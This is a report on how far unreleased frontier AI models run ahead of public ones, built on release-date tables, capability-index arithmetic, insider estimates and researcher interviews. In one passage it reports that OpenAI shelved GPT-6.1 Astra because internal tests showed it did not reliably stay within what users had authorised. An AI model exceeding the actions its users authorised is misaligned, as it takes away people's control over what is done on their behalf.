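# The lag between public and non-public AI, and what ten-to-thirty-year AI forecasts can say

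## What counts as public AI, and how a lag is measured

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on sale today. OpenAI sells access to ChatGPT, Anthropic to Claude and Google DeepMind to Gemini. Each product runs on a model, a large program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each company works with a new model in-house before selling it, and during that time the best AI in existence may be unavailable to customers.

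Two beliefs have grown up around this fact. One is that AI hidden in company or government data centres is years or even decades ahead of what the public sees. The other is that informed people can say today what AI will be like in 2040 or 2050. The beliefs are connected because most forecasts start from systems the forecaster can observe, and a large hidden lead would make that starting point wrong. Neither belief is precise enough to test as stated, because "ahead" could refer to dates or to abilities, and a prediction could be a single year or a spread of probabilities.

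The *public frontier* is the most capable AI system that an ordinary customer can use on a given date. The *non-public frontier* is the most capable system that exists on that date, whoever holds it. The two are the same when the most capable system is available to ordinary customers. In November 2026, the candidates for the public frontier included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the model announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A more capable system is not always more useful. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but a step back in many practical respects, and he kept working mostly with the older Claude Opus 5.5.

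### From training run to public release

Work on a model starts with pretraining, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text and other data. The result is a base model, which normally only the company's own researchers can run. They can already measure its performance. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. A delay at this stage holds back both the company's private and public models, so it does not necessarily change the lag between them.

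Further training teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason at length, use software tools and refuse certain requests. Only staff can use the model at this stage. The company may also distil it by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep the large base model to themselves and serve customers from distilled versions. Customers would then never use the original, even if the company released its products promptly.

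*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the developing organisation, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately broader definition. It includes any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. That definition suits an inspector who wants to know what damage a model can do. The narrower one is better for measuring a lag, because a model that is also on sale does not put its owner further ahead of the public.

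The version of a model that employees use may be able to do more than the one customers later get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read private code or launch training runs. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in what they accomplish, and a release date alone doesn't show that difference.

Safety testing runs alongside the other stages more than it forms a separate one. Company staff do most of it, but some outsiders also get access to non-public systems. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI and US CAISI) non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also quote Anthropic as saying that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of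 the model's development, so internal use began before the model was finished. Linford reports an Anthropic proposal to separate these activities by law, under which Congress would consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models are used to help improve later ones.

A restricted release gives only selected partners or agencies access to the model. OpenAI, for instance, offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The usual argument is that defenders need time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game in which a restricted release gives the defender the newest system and leaves the attacker one generation behind. The benefit in this game comes from the difference in ability between the two sides,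 so raising both to the same higher level does not produce it.

A model's public release can be spread over several dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, may publish the weights later still. The Chinese company Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: announcement, access through the developer's servers, publication of the weights, and deployment by a particular kind of user. For the public frontier, the relevant date is when ordinary customers get access, by whichever route.

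Not every model completes this sequence. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider may use a model only internally for its entire lifetime. Public access can also end. *Think Fast* (2026), a comparison of models going back to 2019, used stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because the originals are no longer available.

### Who could hold something better

AI companies are the obvious holders of non-public AI, and the stages above describe how their lead arises and ends. Some evidence about this lead exists, but not much. Kwon and Casper note that external products generate user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas information about internal systems becomes public only when the company chooses to disclose it.

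A government agency that uses a company's model might receive it early, with fewer refusals, or on a classified network, which carries secret material and is kept apart from the internet. The agency might also add secret data of its own. But the model still comes from the company, so the government's general lead over the public should not be much larger than the company's. Evidence that an army or intelligence service uses an advanced commercial model is not evidence that the state has built a better one.

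The belief in decades of hidden AI progress usually assumes that a government builds its own systems. Such a programme would need chips, electricity, researchers and data, and it would have to outperform the companies while staying hidden from them. Stix and colleagues limit their analysis to companies but allow that these might one day merge with government projects or come under partial state control. That would blur the distinction between company and government AI, but it would not show that a separate government programme exists now.

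### Measures of capability and of resources

Saying that one AI system is ahead of another requires a scale. A single benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, no longer separates the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is relative to the others by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169.

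ECI scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's current method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value means little by itself. To learn what a model with a given score can do, one has to convert the score into expected results on particular benchmarks.

The time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes such horizons, and a reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* praised them as easier to interpret because a benchmark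 score only ranks models against one another. A horizon still depends on the tasks and on how the tester runs the model. *Think Fast* estimates horizons for models told not to write out their reasoning, and some wrote it out anyway so often that the researchers had to force the format of their answers. Forcing the format lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on one benchmark and slightly raised it on two others.

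Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved, and the running time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision typical of training. Running 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of that speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Better methods can extract more ability from the same compute, so compute limits what somebody could have trained but doesn't determine how good the result is.

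Because companies use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. A stock of a million H100-equivalents might contain no H100s. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that newly added AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. For a hidden programme, measures of chips and power are more useful than ECI, because outsiders cannot test a secret model, but chips and power stations are physical things that somebody has to make.

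### Release lag and capability gap

The release lag for a given level of capability is the time between when anyone first reaches that level and when the public can first use a system at that level. Suppose a company is the first to build a model with an ECI of 180, in March, and customers can first use a system at that level in August. The lag is five months. It is still five months if the company never releases its model and a competitor starts selling an equally capable one in August.

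The definition also shows how much one must assume to believe in decades of hidden progress. Even a constant ten-year lag would mean that someone had a system equal to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2016, about seven months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design that today's language models build on.

In practice, researchers estimate a lag by matching scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity scores about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both groups are public, so the result does not estimate the lag between public and internal models, but the method would be the same if companies published dated scores for their internal models. The date when an internal model first reached a given level is the harder one to establish. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems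 can change continuously, without the distinct versions that customers require, and a model may pass the level in the middle of training, before anybody tests it. If no public model has reached that level yet, an observer can give only a minimum for the lag.

The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the non-public and the public frontier on one date. It follows from the lag. Write *C(t)* for the non-public frontier's score at time *t* and *L* for the release lag. The public has today what the leader had *L* ago, so:

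gap = *C(t)* − *C(t − L)* ≈ *L* × speed of progress

The approximation holds if the speed is the average over the period of the lag. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without that feature is 6 points a year. A six-month lag therefore amounts to 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Seven points is nearly the difference in Epoch AI's table between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, which were released about eight months apart. If progress speeds up, a company could therefore get further ahead of the public in ability while keeping the same release schedule.

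How much the gap grows depends on the measure. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The gap in time horizon is better expressed as a ratio, because horizons grow by doubling. If they double every six months, a six-month lag means the non-public system can handle tasks twice as long as the public one can.

Acceleration also shows up late in public models. Suppose non-public progress speeds up from 7 to 14 ECI points a year while the lag stays at six months. Over the next half-year the gap widens from 3.5 points to 7, yet newly released models keep improving at the old rate, because they reflect non-public progress from before the speedup. This delay matters most for R&D feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, because the effect would begin inside the companies.

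### What kind of claim a forecast makes

The second belief also needs care, because "predicting AI in 2040" can mean several things. A point forecast names one date or value, such as "Machines will do all office work by 2040." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect made another when he said, as Stix and colleagues quote him, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026–2027. "Most likely" tells readers which period he favoured, but not whether the chance of a much later date is 5% or 45%. A target instead describes what a company is trying to do, without giving a probability that it will succeed. One example is OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kwon and Casper cite.

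A probability distribution spreads belief over all the possible dates. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% covering later dates and never. The median is then 2040, but someone with a very different view, almost certain of a date between 2038 and 2042, could have the same median. One outcome seldom proves a distribution right or wrong, but over many forecasts one can check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking gets harder as the forecast horizon (the number of years between the forecast and the date it concerns) grows, because the result of a forecast made 25 years ahead takes 25 years to arrive.

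A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else holds, for instance that the ECI frontier will gain 140 points in ten years if it keeps rising by 14 a year. The arithmetic is correct, but growth may not continue at that rate. To get an overall probability, a forecaster has to weight the probability in each case by how likely that case is. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance if present growth continues and a 20% chance if it stops, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, so quoting the 80% without its condition would overstate the event's probability. Forecasts based on released models also depend on the often unstated condition that no much better non-public system already exists.

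## Release records of AI models

AI companies seldom publish the date a new model first worked, but evidence of it often becomes public. A company may mention when training ended or when its staff began using the model. An outside tester may report when it got access, or the company may announce the model months before selling it. The time from one of these dates to the public release is an estimate of the release lag.

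The measured lag depends heavily on the start date. Pretraining ends before staff have a finished model to use, and outsiders usually hear of the model later still, so the same model can appear to have had a lag of months or of days. A start date that comes from an announcement or a tester gives only a minimum lag. The table's last column converts each lag into ECI points at about 15 a year, or 1.25 a month, which is close to the recent pace. At that rate, a two-month lag corresponds to 2.5 points and a seven-month lag to nearly 9.

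| Model | Start date used | Public release | Lag | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Nearly 9 |
| o1 | Press reports of Q*, November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | About 10 months | 12.5 |
| o1 | Outside tester's access, 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | 0.4 |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 3.8 months | 4.8 |
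| GPT-5 | Outside tester's access, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | None by 28 August 2025 | Over a month | No overall score |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide staff use, 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 months | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 months | 2.6 |
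| GPT-5.5 | Outside tester's access, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's statement about the unreleased model, 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First announced result, September 2026 | None by 6 October 2026 | Unknown | No overall score |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report of its shelving, 28 September 2026 | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least 7 weeks, if GPT-6.2 matches it | 2 |
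| Gemini 4 Argon | Announcement, 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | At least 13 days | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Latest training data, June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | At most 5.3 months | At most 6.6 |

### From GPT-4 to the olympiad model

GPT-4's seven-month lag is the longest in the table with a reasonably firm start date. In August 2022, OpenAI finished pretraining the model and began looking for outside experts to test it, according to the system card (the safety document a company publishes with a model) that miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The end of pretraining is an early starting point, since the model still had further training to come. The conversion to 9 points also uses today's pace, but ECI scores rose only about half as fast before April 2024, so OpenAI's lead over the public was probably nearer 5 points.

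For later models, the dates on which outside testers got access suggest much shorter lags. An AI model did most of the research for miclchen's list of these dates, with human spot checks, and the list covers only models with a disclosed date. The UK's AI testing institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and began testing Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before. METR had a version of GPT-5 for four weeks, apparently the longest documented period among recent models. But companies choose when to let testers in, so Anthropic may have had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for longer than a week before launch. The version tested may also differ from the one released.

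Estimates of the lag for o1 differ by a factor of about thirty, depending on the start date. Press reports in November 2023 described a secret OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, which commentators later identified with o1. Counting from those reports gives a lag of ten months. Counting from 3 September 2024, when METR received the preview version of o1, gives nine days. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long OpenAI had a system as capable as o1 before release. Nine days is too short because OpenAI had the model before sharing it with METR. The ten-month figure is unreliable because a report that researchers have a promising method does not establish that they already have a model with the abilities of the later product.

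The dates for o3 are clearer because OpenAI announced the model and its test results long before selling it. Epoch AI lists it as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Its scores also allow a rough check on the conversion to ECI points. Anthropic released its flagship Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while o3 was still unavailable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and o3 scores 147.3. The difference of 5.2 points is close to the 4.8 from the conversion. The agreement is partly luck, since the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap and o3's score is for the version customers got in April, which OpenAI may have improved since December.

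In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, wrote at the end of August that the model would not be released for months. GPT-5 had gone on sale a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI was selling one model while holding another that was better at competition mathematics, though not necessarily better overall.

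### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to its system card, early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, to use in defending software against attack.

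Accounts of how long the model was used internally before the announcement range from about a month to at least six weeks. The dates in the system card give exactly six weeks, but this is a minimum because the people who trained and reviewed the model must have run it before 24 February. The lower figure may be counted from a later version.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to ordinary customers. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for approved partners. The two products share one underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The public had therefore waited 15 weeks for that level of ability, except in the subjects that Fable 5's safeguards block, unless another company's product reached it sooner. Mythos Preview was internal for the first six weeks,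 and for the other nine the public knew about it but could not use it.

The converted figure of 4.3 ECI points may be too low here, because the conversion assumes average progress and, according to the system card, the model's gains were above the previous trend. Assuming steady progress would also have underestimated a more recent gain. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's record by 5 points after 67 days, when a constant pace of 15 points a year would have produced fewer than 3.

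Public access to Fable 5 initially lasted three days. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and later restored them. During the suspension, customers went back to older models. A table with one release date per model does not show such an interruption.

Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two, released in September, as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November (Anthropic, *Announcements*). With each pair, the public received the model's general abilities on the same day as the approved partners. Customers still waited while the model was internal, but not for the additional nine weeks that followed the announcement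 of Mythos Preview.

### Releases from September to November 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Customers began getting access on 3 September, so the model existed at least 27 days before then. According to OpenAI's list of releases, GPT-6 rolled out globally to everyone in ChatGPT on 7 October.

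The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI followed it on 5 November with the restricted GPT-6 Cyber, available to a small first group of customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. It planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its security programme, which would still leave ordinary customers without the model.

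OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI began selling a cheaper relative, GPT-6.1 Sol, the following day, and released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's claim does not cover the shelved model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is about as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, the public waited at least seven weeks for those capabilities. If OpenAI gave up some ability in GPT-6.2 Astra in exchange for better behaviour, the public still does not have everything GPT-6.1 Astra could do.

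Gemini 4 Argon has the shortest lag of the autumn, measured from its announcement. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google introduced it on 30 September to cybersecurity organisations in its Fairwind programme, which restricts use to approved teams. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the general release on 13 October. Google's headline described the model as available to everyone, but Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*, reported a rollout to paying subscribers of the Gemini app, and Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* said free users still had to wait.

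Google's engineers must have had Argon for longer than 13 days. Digital Trends repeats the company's claims that Argon raised the number of code changes submitted by AI agents inside Google by more than 35% and that Chrome engineers used it to restructure hundreds of files. The 35% increase would be hard to measure within days. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the release followed months of delays. This might mean that the lag was months long, or that Argon was not yet good enough to sell.

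Besides the new OpenAI and Anthropic models, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon on 10, 12 and 18 November and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the 16th. It also gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, the date after which the model has little or no training data. A model trained on material from June 2026 cannot have been finished before that month, so the version on sale was at most 5.3 months old when Anthropic released it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that agents running an earlier version had already rewritten one of its critical services in another programming language, so the model was not brand new at release either.

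### Models and functions missing from the record

A table of this kind can include only disclosed models, which biases it towards short lags. A model that a company has kept secret for two years and still hasn't disclosed does not appear. Companies certainly have undisclosed models of some kind. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal language models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But a company developing one product makes many experimental versions of it, most of them no better than the final one. The leak therefore shows that internal models are numerous, but not that any of the 52 was far ahead of xAI's public model.

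The table can also overstate the lag, because it mostly compares a company's private model with the same company's later product, and a competitor may release a comparable product sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in some kinds of work, the public's lag in those was shorter than 3.5 months.

Specialised models may give their owners a real lead in one field, but converting that lead into points on a general index would be misleading. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and warned that results without a formally checked proof could contain errors. Even if most of the results are correct, they are not evidence that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at programming or legal work. Epoch AI's table also lists an "AI co-mathematician"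 from Google DeepMind, marked "Unreleased" and without an ECI score.

The public version of a model may also lack functions that the private one has. Fable 5's classifiers filter out requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable 5 otherwise performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. The difference was therefore small for most customers, but biologists had much more reason to notice it, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress.

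So the lag for the same model can differ by subject. For general work, the public got access to Mythos Preview's level of capability after 15 weeks. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.2 still blocked most tasks in November, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. That was eight and a half months after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview. Verified security professionals could apply for Mythos 5.2, but ordinary customers had no date for when they would get those functions.

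### Reasons for holding a model back

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of the danger to others. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, did not require the restriction. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. He says OpenAI withheld GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, out of general caution, whereas Mythos posed a specific danger. His claim leaves out research systems such as the olympiad model, which OpenAI announced but did not release.

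The wait then depended on safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that it had spent the previous months improving its classifiers and now considered them robust enough. It had also deliberately made them so strict that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, to release the model sooner. This suggests that companies can shorten the delay somewhat by accepting that the released model will do less.

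A model's own behaviour can be an obstacle to its release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. A shortage of computing capacity can also leave many customers without a model after its release, or limit how long they have it. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers were to pay for it separately until the company had enough capacity to restore it.

Some of the reasons concern other AI developers. Fable 5 has a classifier against work on building frontier language models, and Anthropic says in the system card that it worries about speeding up companies whose safety measures may not match the power of their models. Delaney and Acharya suggest a more self-interested motive. A model that speeds up AI research is more valuable to its owner if competitors cannot use it. They point to an internal coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and gave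 only to its engineers. The release records offer little direct support for this motive as an explanation of past delays, since Anthropic and OpenAI eventually sold most of the general models in the table. It could become more important as AI does more of the research, and it would give developers a reason to keep models secret in ways that release records cannot detect.

### The lag of open-weight models

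People who need a downloadable model face a second lag, between the best closed models on sale and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. The May estimate covers the period since January 2026 and corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

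For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with a score of 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on sale since March, scores 157.7. Kimi K2.6 was thus at least five months and about 6 points behind closed models that anyone could pay to use.

These figures also show that the conversion between months and points is rough. An average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points imply progress of 2 points a month. Yet closed models took eight and a half months, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, to gain the same 8 points. Scores rise in jumps when companies release models, so the number of points that corresponds to a four-month lag depends on which jumps fall within it. The table's ECI value for any single model could easily be wrong by several points.

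The two lags add up for anyone who relies on open-weight models. If a company uses a model internally for three and a half months before releasing it, and open-weight developers need another four months to match it, people who rely on open-weight models are more than seven months behind the non-public frontier. A competitor would probably need longer than four months to match a secret model, because open-weight developers can study the closed models on sale and train on their outputs, which nobody outside the company can do with a secret model.

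Open-weight models can, however, restore functions that companies remove from their public products, because someone who runs a model on their own computers does not have to send requests through the developer's classifiers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A downloadable model half a year behind may be the best an ordinary user can get for cyber work that Fable 5.2 refuses.

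### Delays by country

The public frontier can also differ between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. In the EU, Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases.

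Most of these delays involved models that were not the best available at the time. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the ECI. EU users had to wait once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached them on its web app 71 days after it reached American users. At 15 points a year, that delay would be worth almost 3 points, but European developers and anyone else with a little technical skill could use the model from the first day through Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

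GovAI counts 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as limited computing capacity or missing language support. The researchers inferred these causes from public sources, so companies' private reasons may have differed. Delays have become rarer, and the researchers found no case from the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. They think European access now depends more on restricted releases and American policy, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls.

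## Insider estimates, interviews and disclosure rules

Release records cover only the models that companies have disclosed. Employees and people who regularly talk to them know about some of the others. Two published estimates from 2026 put the companies' overall lead at two to two and a half months. The figures are similar but measure different things, and neither comes from a calculation that an outsider could check.

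### Two estimates of about two months

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026) compares having a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to its private information, with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and has many contacts at AI companies. Company staff he asked informally gave a similar median, but he would like someone to run a proper survey.

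Shlegeris reached the figure by judging how much more staff know than outsiders in three areas. Their biggest advantage is in safety work. Outsiders know very little, for instance, about how a company trains a model's character. Staff have a smaller advantage in knowing what new models can do, because companies now release most models soon after finishing and testing them. He considers technical secrets the least important of the three, since outsiders can learn much about how developers train AI from open-weight models. There have been exceptions, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its performance. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

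The 2.5 months therefore measure information, not capability, so it would be a mistake to convert Shlegeris's estimate into ECI points. An employee could learn a great deal about a company's training methods even if its unreleased model were no better than the one on sale. And a company can hold a much better model without giving its staff much of an information advantage if it publishes the test results, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate also depends on how much a person already knows. Shlegeris hears rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so a job at one of the companies would teach most other people more than it would teach him.

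The second estimate, from the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), does concern capability. It puts undisclosed models at the top companies about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. That amounts to about 2.5 ECI points, but the institute gives no derivation, and its one dated example is the four months between the announcement and release of o3, a model OpenAI had disclosed. The institute also counts Mythos 5 as part of the publicly known frontier, although only approved partners can use it, so the lead over what ordinary customers can use would be longer, at least in cybersecurity.

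The institute, a think tank supportive of the Trump administration, uses the figure to argue that the government should get access to undisclosed models, so it has little reason to choose a low number. Two months is still plausible, given release lags of a few weeks to a few months for most recent models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says only that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, and that this period has shortened since GPT-4.

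Company staff occasionally comment on the gap in public. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of those the public could use for free. Three months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas. Her remark may have been accurate about general ability at the time, but listeners could not have predicted o1's improvements from it.

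Such statements are hard to interpret because the companies have reasons both to understate their lead, which reassures the public and regulators, and to overstate it, which appeals to investors. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that the companies' dependence on investors encourages them to exaggerate what their systems can do.

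### What researchers expect companies to do

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four others had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked them to suppose that AI could significantly speed up AI research, then asked whether companies would release such models or keep them internal.

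Twenty participants gave answers clear enough to classify. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company. Participants generally used "internal" to mean that customers would not get the model, which did not necessarily rule out access for governments.

The study's abstract gives a higher number, reporting that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for their own use. The paper does not explain the difference, and adding the six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16. Claude, an AI model, sorted the transcripts into these categories, and the researchers did not measure how closely two human readers would have agreed on the answers. "About half" is a safer summary than either exact figure.

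The sample is also unlikely to represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also looked for critics, but researchers who consider the subject a waste of time would probably have declined. Most importantly, the question was about a future kind of model, so the answers are forecasts of what companies will do, not estimates of how far ahead the companies were in 2025.

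### Whether the gap will widen

The most common argument for a wider gap, raised in 12 of the 25 interviews, is that a model good at AI research would, if released, help competitors as much as its owner. Ten participants mentioned the shortage of computing power, which means that using chips to answer customers' questions leaves fewer for experiments. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. If so, a company would lose money by selling that computing to customers for close to its cost.

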